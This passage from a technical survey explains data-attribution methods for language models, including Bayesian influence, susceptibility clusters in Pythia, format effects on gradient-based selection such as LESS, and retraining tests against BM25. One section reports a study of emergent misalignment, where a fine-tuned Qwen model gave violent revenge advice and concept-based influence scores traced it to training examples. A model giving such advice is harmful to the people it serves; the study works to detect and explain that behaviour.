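The second term arises because the probabilities must still add up to 1.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to samples near a trained network. If φ is the loss on x′, the Bayesian influence of x on x′ is the loss kernel with its sign reversed. A positive covariance means giving x more weight would lower the average loss on x′. The formula is exact for the sampling distribution and needs no inverse Hessian, but it predicts the average over many nearby networks, which may differ from the result of retraining a single network.

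One forward pass gives the loss on every token of a text, so the method can compare individual tokens with little compute. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", between "3" and "three", and between "objectives" and "goals". They perturbed only the attention weights, so noise in the output layer did not cause these matches. They present the examples only as illustrations, but the examples suggest that the method can connect tokens with related meanings as well as identical ones.

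In retraining tests on a small image classifier, Bayesian influence did about as well as EK-FAC, the approximate influence function, and better than gradient dot products. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, it did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling, and say the best values of β, γ and the step size for language models are not yet well understood.

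EK-FAC was about five times faster than Bayesian influence on the image classifier. But for the largest Pythia models, with only 18 queries and 400 training texts, Bayesian influence was about 100 times faster because it avoids the slow curvature calculation. This advantage shrinks as the dataset grows, since every draw requires a forward pass over all the examples.

### Susceptibilities

The loss kernel doesn't show which part of the network connects two examples. Susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced, address this by measuring how the loss on a token varies with perturbations to one component, such as an attention head. For a component C and a token y that follows the context x, the susceptibility is

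χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ − L]

where ℓ is the loss on y and L is the average loss. The quantity φ_C is the rise in the average loss when only C's weights differ from their trained values. Subtracting L from ℓ removes the effect that a perturbation has on tokens in general. If χ is strongly negative, perturbations to C that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more. By the formula for Bayesian influence, χ also describes how C would respond if the token had slightly more weight in the training data.

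Each token then has a list of susceptibilities, one per component, and researchers can compare these lists. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared the lists for 780,000 tokens, using 32 components of Pythia-14M. The tokens came in equal numbers from 13 kinds of text, including legal documents, emails, computer code and maths problems.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect clusters. They describe the statistics of text as a combination of patterns, called modes, such as the choice between a capitalised word and a new line after a full stop. A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes. The weights depend only on the text and measure how much each mode accounts for that token in that context. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities.

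Nobody can compute the modes of real text exactly, so the researchers can't check which ones produce a given cluster. Each attention head contributes only one number, so the theory also allows the model to process two tokens in the same cluster with different parts of the same head.

### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues standardised the susceptibilities of each component and subtracted each token's average, so that a response common to all components wouldn't dominate. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. In this network they looked for groups of tokens with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's total link strength that leads outside it.

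To find such a group, the algorithm starts a random walk at a randomly chosen token. At each step the walk moves to a linked token or, with a probability of 0.001, jumps back to the start. The algorithm ranks tokens by how often the walk would visit them and cuts the list where the conductance is lowest. It rejects groups that have fewer than 20 tokens or include nearly every token the walk reached. It then sets aside the tokens it has dealt with and starts again from another token.

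This produced 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, so about 36% of the tokens were not in any cluster. Spectral clustering would have assigned every token to a cluster.

Most of the clusters correspond to patterns of grammar, mathematical notation, code or document layout, and some to fixed phrases such as "United States". The method often separates different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and opening quotation marks are largely separate from closing ones. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as variable names after a multiplication sign or the verbs "will", "must" and "should" after a subject.

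One cluster contains the answers "True" and "False" to maths problems. As with Rosser's True/False atom, this cluster may reflect only the answer format.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. They also checked 30 random tokens from each of 12 clusters. In seven of the clusters, the description fitted more than 90% of the sampled tokens. They did not report how often the same descriptions fitted tokens from other clusters.

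As a further check, they compared the clusters with features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the activations of Pythia-70M. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match, and nearly all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The matched clusters are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the sampling method, though it and the autoencoder could both be responding to the same obvious patterns in the text.

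The clusters also persisted in larger models. Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the conductance of the original clusters in each. Random groups have a conductance of about 1, and the clusters' values were well below that, so tokens in the same cluster tended to remain neighbours. Clustering the larger models directly found only 241 to 358 clusters, which they suggest is because sampling is harder in larger models and distances are noisier with more components. Most of the patterns in these clusters had already appeared in Pythia-14M. The calculations took up to five days per model on 16 to 40 H200 processors.

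### Comparison with plain noise and gradient clusters

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the low-loss factor matters by setting β to zero, which leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights. They then repeated the analysis on the same tokens.

| | Low-loss sampling | Gaussian noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Average variety of tokens in a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
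| Variance along the main direction | 71% | 87% |

With Gaussian noise, the components responded much more alike, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The number of clusters is a crude measure of quality, and the researchers acknowledge that no clear measure exists. But the failure to separate opening from closing quotation marks, a basic distinction, is good evidence that low-loss sampling provides information that Gaussian noise doesn't.

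Gaussian noise turns the loss kernel into gradient similarity, but this test used susceptibilities, so it was not a test against gradient clusters. Susceptibilities compare a token's loss with the average loss, which has almost no gradient near a minimum. With small Gaussian noise, they therefore mostly reflect the curvature of the token's loss within each component.

Gordon and colleagues compare their results only briefly with those of Quanta Discovery from Gradients. They note that the two methods would have a formal mathematical relationship if the loss landscape were not degenerate, and that most of Michaud and colleagues' clusters group predictions of the same token. Both methods produced a cluster of line breaks in text with a limited line length.

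Susceptibility clusters may contain a wider range of tokens, but the published results don't show this. Of the 12 patterns that Gordon and colleagues highlight on their map, seven involve only one token. The two studies also used different models and selected their tokens differently. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same tokens in the same model, then check how often each separates different uses of a single token.

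## When gradients follow the form of an answer

Researchers have found that gradient similarity mostly tracks the format of an answer. Xia and colleagues made a different claim about LESS, their method for choosing training data by comparing gradients. They wrote that it "goes beyond surface form cues" to find examples that exercise the reasoning a task needs. If they are right, gradient similarity is a good guide to what the network has to do to answer a question.

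Xia and colleagues give the example of a Bengali question about a history passage, which asks when Bengal was divided and has the answer 1905. A search for matching words selected a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, and a search by activations selected a Bengali hate speech classification exercise. LESS selected an English question about a passage on quantum computers, with the answer 1998. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that LESS matches the type of reasoning rather than the language. But the answer to both questions is a year taken from a passage, so the example is also consistent with LESS matching the form of the answer.

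Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because task and format are usually correlated. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, tend to be multiple choice. If two such tests produce similar gradients, the reason could be that both require factual knowledge or that both are answered with a letter.

### Asking the same questions in different formats

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two by rewriting the same questions in several formats. They used five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), GSM8K (school maths), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of Python code). They put each benchmark into seven answer formats, which they sorted into three classes:

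| Class | Answer formats |
|---|---|
| Binary judgement | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured output | JSON, a notation that programs can read |

This gave 35 datasets. Any two can share a benchmark, a format class, both or neither. The wrong options in the multiple-choice versions were plausible, such as near misses for the maths problems.

For each of 64 examples per dataset, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss averaged over the answer tokens. They left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that shared answer words could not create similarity through those weights. They compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity over all 4,096 pairs with one example from each.

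An average like this is lower when the individual gradients are noisy, so it needs a correction. Kim and colleagues treat each gradient, scaled to length 1, as a direction common to its dataset plus independent noise. Let c_A be the average cosine between different examples in dataset A, and c_B the same for dataset B. The average cosine between the datasets is then

(cosine between the two common directions) × √(c_A c_B)

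Suppose the average cosine is 0.25 within A, 0.16 within B and 0.08 between them. The factor √(0.25 × 0.16) is 0.2, so the corrected cosine is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format class and near 0.0 for the same benchmark in different format classes. By this measure, two versions of a benchmark in different format classes were about as unrelated as datasets that shared neither benchmark nor format class. The 280 pairs of such datasets averaged −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03.

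These figures are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Format also came out ahead at ten pretraining checkpoints each of an OLMo model and a Pythia model, and after each stage of OLMo's later training to follow instructions. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or one point in training.

Repeated answer tokens don't fully explain the similarity, since A–D and 1–4 use different symbols and still aligned. (JSON is weaker evidence, because it is alone in its class and its answers share the same wrapper.)

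A corrected cosine of 0.4 describes the common directions of two datasets, and individual pairs of examples can be far less similar, as in the calculation above. The average can also hide similarity between two versions of the same question. When the same 64 questions appear in two formats, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs match a question with itself. If those pairs had a cosine of 0.25 and all the others had zero, the average would be about 0.004. Dividing by a correction factor of 0.2 gives about 0.02, which Kim and colleagues count as zero. The experiment therefore shows that a benchmark has no common direction that persists when the format class changes, but a particular question could still leave a recognisable trace in its gradient.

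Gradients may also depend on the task among datasets that share an answer format. Two gradient directions with a cosine of 0.4 are about 66 degrees apart, so something besides the format must distinguish the datasets.

### What LESS selected

Kim and colleagues then examined the training examples that Xia and colleagues had released. LESS had selected 5% of its training pool for each of three targets. The first, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The second, BBH, has difficult reasoning problems whose example answers include the reasoning steps (a chain of thought). The third, TydiQA, has questions with short answers taken from passages in nine languages.

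A program sorted the examples by answer format, using simple rules. It agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. The researchers divided each format's share of the selection by its share of the pool:

| Target | Format of the target's answers | Share of the selection relative to the pool | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 3.7 times | 0.9% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 2.4 times | 3.2% |
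| TydiQA | Short answer | 1.9 times | 25.1% |

The pattern was stable across the three random seeds. The figure for BBH depends on which examples count as chain of thought. The program missed many examples from a source made up of written-out reasoning, and counting that whole source as chain of thought lowers the figure to 1.7.

For MMLU, LESS selected letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool, but they were so rare there that they made up only about 3% of the selection. Long answers made up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the selection, or 0.2 times their share. Most of the examples LESS chose for MMLU must therefore have had brief answers other than letters.

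Xia and colleagues had noticed part of this. LESS took most of its examples for BBH from the source with written-out reasoning, and for TydiQA it favoured a source with many questions about passages. They considered these choices sensible, and they may be right. We can't tell from the selections alone whether the format or the task was responsible, because the two are also correlated in the training pool. But the selections do suggest that the effect in the controlled experiment carries over to a method people use.

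### A possible explanation

Format might matter so much because of how the gradient factorises. Each layer contributes terms of the form (d·d′)(a·a′) to the dot product of two examples' gradients, so similar activations a add nothing if the errors d are perpendicular. The loss here covers only the answer, so the errors start from the answer tokens.

Suppose a model has not yet learned that it should reply "True" or "False". It gives each of them a probability of 0.2 and gives 0.6 to "Paris", the answer it would otherwise write. The output errors are:

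| Correct answer | Error on "True" | Error on "False" | Error on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| False | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

If the two answers are equally common, the average training step raises the probability of both "True" and "False". A set of maths problems in the same format would produce the same two entries of −0.3, although its third entry would fall on a number instead of "Paris". The dot product of the two average errors would be 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If one of the datasets were multiple-choice instead, its negative errors would fall on the letters. The dot product would then be close to zero, apart from the contribution of any words whose probability both formats lower, however similar the activations are.

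This explanation is untested, since Kim and colleagues did not measure the errors and activations separately. It needs a further assumption to cover A–D and 1–4, whose errors fall on different tokens. The model may represent option labels in similar ways, so that the errors become similar by the time they reach the inner layers.

If this explanation is right, the effect should weaken as a model learns the format. Once the model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.5 each, the errors are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which average to zero. The remaining part of each gradient depends on which answer is correct.

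### Shuffled labels

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) found this kind of weakening in an earlier experiment, described in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to say whether one sentence follows from another by answering "True" or "False". They also made a copy of the dataset with the labels shuffled, which can teach a model the answer format but not how to tell which answer is right.

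At the start of training, the gradients from the real and shuffled labels had a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, it had fallen to about 0.2. By step 300, the model had learned the format so thoroughly that it answered 90% of general-knowledge questions with "True" or "False", even though the prompt included an example of the proper kind of answer.

The experiment compares gradients for whole batches. Shuffling the labels hardly changes how many of each kind a batch contains, so the average error stays almost the same even though many individual errors change. The gradients of single examples would probably differ more. Still, the result is good evidence that a model mostly learns the format in the first steps of fine-tuning, and a reason to distrust similarities computed before it has learned that format.

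It's less clear why the effect persists in the instruction-tuned models that Kim and colleagues tested, since these were presumably trained on many multiple-choice questions. The noise correction may partly explain this. If the common push towards a format shrinks, the cosines within each dataset shrink along with the cosine between datasets, so their ratio can stay near 0.4.

### Answer length

Length is another aspect of form that affects the comparison, even with cosine similarity. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the examples chosen for MMLU were on average about a seventh as long as randomly selected ones, those for TydiQA about two-fifths as long, and those for BBH almost the same length. These differences follow the length of the answers in the target tasks, which range from single letters to written-out reasoning.

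In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a related bias when they used LESS to select data for seven tasks at once. MMLU, which has the shortest answers, received the highest average scores, although the training data consisted mostly of maths, coding and logic problems. Across six of the seven tasks, the correlation between average score and answer length was −0.77. The seventh, a test of following detailed instructions, did not fit the pattern.

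Six tasks are very few for a correlation, and across individual examples the correlation was only −0.08. Tasks with short answers also differ from the others in many ways, including format, so length may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the high scores for MMLU were misleading. Llama-3-8B scored 64.7 on MMLU after training on the selected 10% of the data, compared with 64.9 after training on a random 10%.

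Their remedy first puts the scores for each target example on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over the training pool. It then adds training examples one at a time, favouring whichever target the selection so far serves worst. At the same 10% budget, this raised the average over the seven tasks from 44.4 to 46.0. The method stops easy-to-match tasks from dominating, but examples can still match a given task by format.

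### When matching the format is useful

LESS may still serve its purpose, since its selections for a single benchmark beat random ones. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, but they dispute the explanation for the gains and warn that the gains may not carry over to data in which format and task are less closely connected.

The best evidence for gradients comes from Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They compared LESS gradients with the model's activations and with text embeddings, using the same selection procedure for all three. For each measure, they sorted the candidate training examples into ten groups by distance from the target examples, then trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. Only distance between gradients reliably predicted the loss on the target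 examples after training. With the other two measures, the most distant group sometimes gave the lowest loss.

Among the models trained on the closest groups, the one chosen using text embeddings was more accurate than the one chosen using gradients on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. With a different pool of training data, activations and embeddings matched or outperformed gradients on the final tasks.

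A preference for format could produce this mismatch. The loss falls when a model learns to answer with a letter, even if it gets no better at choosing the right one. Nayak and colleagues did not test this explanation, and others are possible, since loss and accuracy often diverge in instruction tuning. Their results support using gradients to predict a change in loss, a use that follows from the mathematics, but give much less support to the idea that gradients identify skills.

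Another reply is that the controlled experiment is narrow. It covers only English question answering, and the researchers chose the format classes themselves. None of the seven formats includes written-out reasoning. When the answer is a single letter, the loss can reflect little of the question's subject. A full solution to a maths problem contains many tokens that depend on the maths, so the balance between format and subject could be different there. The experiment also uses examples with a marked answer, so it does not settle what influence scores for pretraining documents reflect.

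The hardest objection to dismiss is that format may be part of how the network processes an example. Answering a multiple-choice question requires the network to find the right option and then report its label. Judging whether a proposed answer is true requires a comparison, and writing JSON requires keeping track of brackets and quotation marks. If the network uses the same mechanism to report the label for all multiple-choice questions, their gradients should overlap, and the overlap reflects that shared mechanism.

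Format clusters may be exactly right for studying how a model selects an option, but they are a confound when the question is whether two answers rely on the same knowledge. Rosser's True/False atom and the many single-token clusters in Michaud and colleagues' results are ambiguous in this way.

### Checking for format effects

The most direct way to check whether clusters reflect content or format is to put the same questions into several formats and repeat the analysis. If the clusters reflect content, different versions of a question should stay together. If all the True/False versions move to one cluster and all the multiple-choice versions to another, the clusters reflect format. The formats should be of different types, since changing the answer labels from A–D to 1–4 may change very little.

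Even small changes in wording can change which examples LESS selects. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of each set of target examples, changing only irrelevant wording or layout, and ran LESS on each. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. On Llama-2-7B the average overlap was 48%, so two selections shared about two-thirds of their examples on average. When they changed only the wording of the instructions for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the overlap was 23%.

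They reduced the problem by using gradients from a single layer. For each layer, they measured the size of the gradients and how much the gradients varied between versions of the same example, then chose a layer with large but stable gradients, which was always near the middle of the network. Using only that layer raised the average overlap on Llama-2-7B from 48% to 56%, and combining the result with text similarity raised it to 58%.

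Stability alone doesn't prove that a selection is good, since a method that ignored the target examples would have 100% overlap. But models trained on the new selections scored slightly better on average than models trained on those from LESS. The differences between the versions were minor, so it is unclear whether the chosen layer would withstand a change from True/False to JSON.

Another remedy is to remove what most of the gradients have in common. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, studied long worked solutions to maths problems. Fifty directions accounted for 87 to 89% of the variation in the candidates' gradients. The researchers ranked the candidates by their similarity to each of several sets of target problems, then tried to identify which of five targets had produced each ranking, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was 56% when the rankings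 used only the fifty main directions, and 71% when they used what was left after removing those directions and the average gradient.

Some of those fifty directions may come from mechanisms that most solutions share rather than from format. Removing them helps to tell targets apart, but it could hide similarities that matter when studying mechanisms. Researchers who have the same questions written in several formats can be more selective by subtracting each format's average gradient from the gradients of the examples in that format. This removes the common push towards the format but keeps directions that many examples share for other reasons.

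Minimal pairs do something similar for a single query. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract the score for the incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one, which cancels anything that contributes equally to both gradients. Suppose the correct sentence has the gradient (5, 1) and the incorrect one has (5, −1). A training example with the gradient (1, 0) scores 5 on both, so the difference is zero. An example with the gradient (0, 1) scores 1 and −1, so the difference is 2.

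The choice of answer pair needs care when answers have a fixed format. For true/false questions, subtracting the gradient for "False" from the gradient for "True" cancels the push towards answering in that format, but leaves a push towards "True" over "False". That push may be similar for every question whose answer is "True", whatever its subject. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem with answer letters. Researchers can reduce it by rotating the options so that each question appears with its correct answer in every position, then averaging the results.

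### Replacing the loss with a concept

Both of these remedies still start from the loss on an answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it on the query's side with a quantity chosen to represent the behaviour of interest. They begin with a direction v in the activations of one layer that corresponds to a concept, such as being "evil". The dot product v·a(x′) measures how strongly the concept is active on the query x′. The score of a training example x is then

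∇(v·a(x′))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

This is the usual influence formula with the query's gradient replaced. The backpropagated error for the query now starts from v in the middle of the network instead of from p − e at the output, so the exact words of an answer no longer set the gradient's direction. The training example's gradient still comes from its loss, so format can still affect it.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken maths. They ranked the examples by influence, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. On all four datasets, removing examples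 by concept score changed the ratings more predictably than removing them by ordinary influence functions.

For one query, about revenge, the fine-tuned model gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept scores pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which are much closer to what was wrong with the answer.

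The new score took about as long to compute as the old one, roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature calculation. A simpler method, taking the dot product of v with each training example's activations, took under a minute. It gave the best results on a real collection of conversations between people and assistants, but sometimes failed completely on the mistaken maths, where nothing in the text looks evil. Gradients seem worth the extra computing time when an example's effect on the model is not apparent from its content.

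To use the method, a researcher must know which concept to look for and have a direction that represents it. If the examples used to find that direction differ in tone or length as well as in the concept, the direction may have the same kind of confound. The method suits questions about a known behaviour better than searches for unknown groups, where there is no concept to replace the loss.

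## Testing similarity scores against retraining and word overlap

Kowal and colleagues tested their concept scores by removing high-scoring examples, retraining the model and checking whether its behaviour changed. This is the strongest behavioural test of a similarity score. If a group of training examples supports a model's answer to a query, a model trained without that group should do worse on the query than one trained without another group of the same size. Researchers can also train models on the examples a score favours, as Xia and colleagues did with those that LESS selected.

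The test needs a baseline that takes little compute, and the usual one is BM25, a search formula from the 1990s. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. It doesn't use the model. If removing BM25's top documents and retraining changes the model as much as removing the documents with the highest gradient scores, the gradients are no better than word overlap at finding influential documents.

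### Why researchers remove groups of examples

Removing a single example usually changes a model much less than changing the random seed does. Suppose removing one example lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.001 on average, and this probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 between training runs. Measuring the drop with a standard error half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. If removing 100 such examples lowers the probability by 0.1, eight runs with them and eight without give the same relative precision.

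Removing groups also deals with redundancy, because it can take out every copy of a fact at once. Bae and colleagues found poor correlations when they removed single examples and retrained from scratch, but for both reasons this result doesn't show whether scores can identify important groups.

*TRAK* (2023), which introduced the scoring method of the same name, tests scores by retraining on random halves of the training set. It draws 100 halves and trains five networks on each to average out the effect of the random seed. For a given test example, it adds up the scores of the training examples in each half to predict how well the networks trained on that half will do. It measures the quality of the scores by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's correlation was 0.355 when it used gradients from 100 independently trained networks, and 0.329 when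 it used five.

This procedure tests the scores of all examples, including the many that hardly matter, and it takes 500 training runs. Removing only the highest-scoring examples takes far fewer runs and tests the part of the ranking that people usually look at.

### Recovering a property filtered out of the training data

Retraining can also show where a model learned something, which provides a known answer to check scores against. Sindlinger and colleagues choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, then train one model on all the training sentences and a second only on those without the property. If the first model handles a query correctly and the second doesn't, the first presumably learned the answer from the sentences with the property. A good score should rank those sentences highly for that query.

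They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and studied four constructions. They ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced a correct sentence than an incorrect one, using cosine similarity (without a curvature correction), TrackStar and K-FAC. The table shows the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences, from a sample of 5 million, that contained the construction.

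| Construction | Example pair (correct / incorrect) | Accuracy, full → filtered model | Cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% → 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% → 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% → 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
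| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% → 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and plain cosine did worst on three of them.

The factual test used relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three phrasings. They removed every sentence that mentioned both entities and, for the less common entities, sentences that mentioned either one. TrackStar did best in this test, where at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences from the general corpus mentioned both entities, and at most 26% of those from a second model's training data, which was taken from Wikipedia.

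These rates are far above chance, because the sentences about any one fact are a tiny part of a 5-million-sentence sample. The criterion for a hit was also somewhat strict, since a sentence that mentioned only one of the entities counted as a miss even if the researchers had judged it relevant and removed it.

A more serious problem is that filtering barely lowered the models' accuracy. On facts with enough support in the training text, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. The full model had learned only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia that the filtered model had not. The reverse happened for 30 and 158 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these reversals to the filtering, which can remove a wrong answer competing with the right one. Whatever the cause, some of the 52 and 261 facts probably changed for reasons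 unrelated to the missing evidence, especially since the researchers trained each model with only one seed.

### What word overlap explains

BM25 recovered reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best gradient method on wh-islands, but it did worse than that method on the other two constructions and on facts.

BM25's perfect score on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because Sindlinger and colleagues identified reflexives by searching for the words themselves. The correct and incorrect sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for a word such as "himself". For facts, the same subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" share the word "Paris", so only "France" counts, and a sentence that mentions France alone scores about as well as one that mentions both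 Paris and France. BM25 did substantially better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

Gradient scores may also have relied on matching words. When K-FAC retrieved a sentence with the right construction, the sentence usually contained the same key word as the query (96% of the time for reflexives and 79% for polarity items). These results are therefore little evidence that the model treats "himself" and "themselves" alike.

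Many of the other sentences that K-FAC retrieved were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with "boy". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which looks more like an artefact. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

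### Removing influential sentences outside the filters

Dai and colleagues tested whether such partly related sentences matter by removing them. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used hand-written filters to find the sentences that demonstrate it directly, and kept those in the training data. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training data, and retrained from scratch.

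Each retrained model started from the same initial weights as its original and saw the remaining sentences in the same order. The researchers chose the influential sentences using one set of sentence pairs and measured accuracy on another. They also removed three other groups of 60,000 sentences for comparison:

- random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies
- the sentences that BM25 ranked highest for the vocabulary of the test pairs
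- a random sample of direct examples, for the five phenomena that had enough of them

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing matched random ones, for every phenomenon and all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the BM25 sentences or the direct examples.

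Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on other phenomena by a median of 0.3 points, so the damage was fairly specific and went beyond a general decline in the model's English.

Word overlap does not explain the result either. By BM25, the influential sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the test pairs as the random ones were. The influential sentences were more likely to have part of the relevant structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has no relative clause, but it supports a test sentence in which one separates "patients" from "themselves". Dai and colleagues could compare structure for 11 phenomena. Across these, the influential sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones.

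These results change how we should interpret the recovery rates in the filtering experiment, where directly relevant sentences made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential ones for one phenomenon and under 19% for the other 14. A score can therefore retrieve few sentences with the chosen property and still identify sentences that affect the model.

These results should be read with some caution because the largest drops tended to occur on phenomena the models had hardly learned. On one kind of question, for example, the original models were right only 31% of the time, while guessing gives 50%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removal may sometimes have shifted the model's preferences for the test templates without affecting how well it had learned the grammar. The filters may also have missed some direct examples. Even at this small scale, the experiment required 270 retrained models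 and about 5,700 GPU hours.

Behaviours might also be grouped by the training data that supports them. Two phenomena from the same grammatical category shared 11.7% of their influential sentences on average, compared with 5.8% for phenomena from different categories. Clustering the phenomena by this overlap recovered three of the five categories that had more than one member. The overlap is evidence of behavioural similarity because it concerns how the model responds to its training data.

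### Which documents change factual answers

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced a benchmark for finding the training documents that state a given fact, such as that a college is in the United States. BM25 beat both gradients and embeddings on it, even though facts should be an easier case because a document either states them or doesn't.

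Chang and colleagues found the same with TrackStar, but their other measure, the effect of one extra training step on the retrieved texts, gave a different result. Their comparison included Gecko, a text embedding model separate from the model under study.

| Texts searched | Method | Finding texts that state the fact (MRR) | Change in probability of the correct answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
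| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| | Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| | TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 |
| 365 million web passages | BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| | Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| | TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko found statements of the fact more reliably than TrackStar, but training on the text TrackStar selected raised the probability more. Training on sentences that the dataset marks as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points.

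One extra training step is a weak substitute for retraining. It measures almost exactly what a gradient dot product approximates, so the test favours gradient methods. It also shows what a finished model can still learn, which may not reflect how the model originally learned the fact.

Retraining points in the same direction, however. *TRAK* reports an experiment on the 2022 benchmark in which researchers removed the documents that TRAK had selected and trained the model again. Accuracy on the facts fell more than it did when they instead removed the documents that the benchmark lists as stating the facts. BM25 had still been better than TRAK at finding the listed documents. The researchers conclude that the benchmark is probably at fault, since it rewards a method for finding statements of a fact whether or not the model depends on them. (The benchmark fine-tunes a model that has already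 read a great deal of text, so it may have other routes to an answer.)

Chang and colleagues examined what TrackStar retrieves when it does not find a passage that states the fact. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of its entities. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Some of these passages may only make the answer more likely in general, as when many passages mention New York. Others support an inference, as when the top passage for a question about a Dutch writer's native language said that he was born in Amsterdam.

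Of 1,592 queries where the model's answer was marked wrong, 28.5% had a passage supporting that answer, and many of these answers were also correct. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor" when the expected answer was "comedian". For most of the other queries, the influential passages matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was guessing from a name or a common association.

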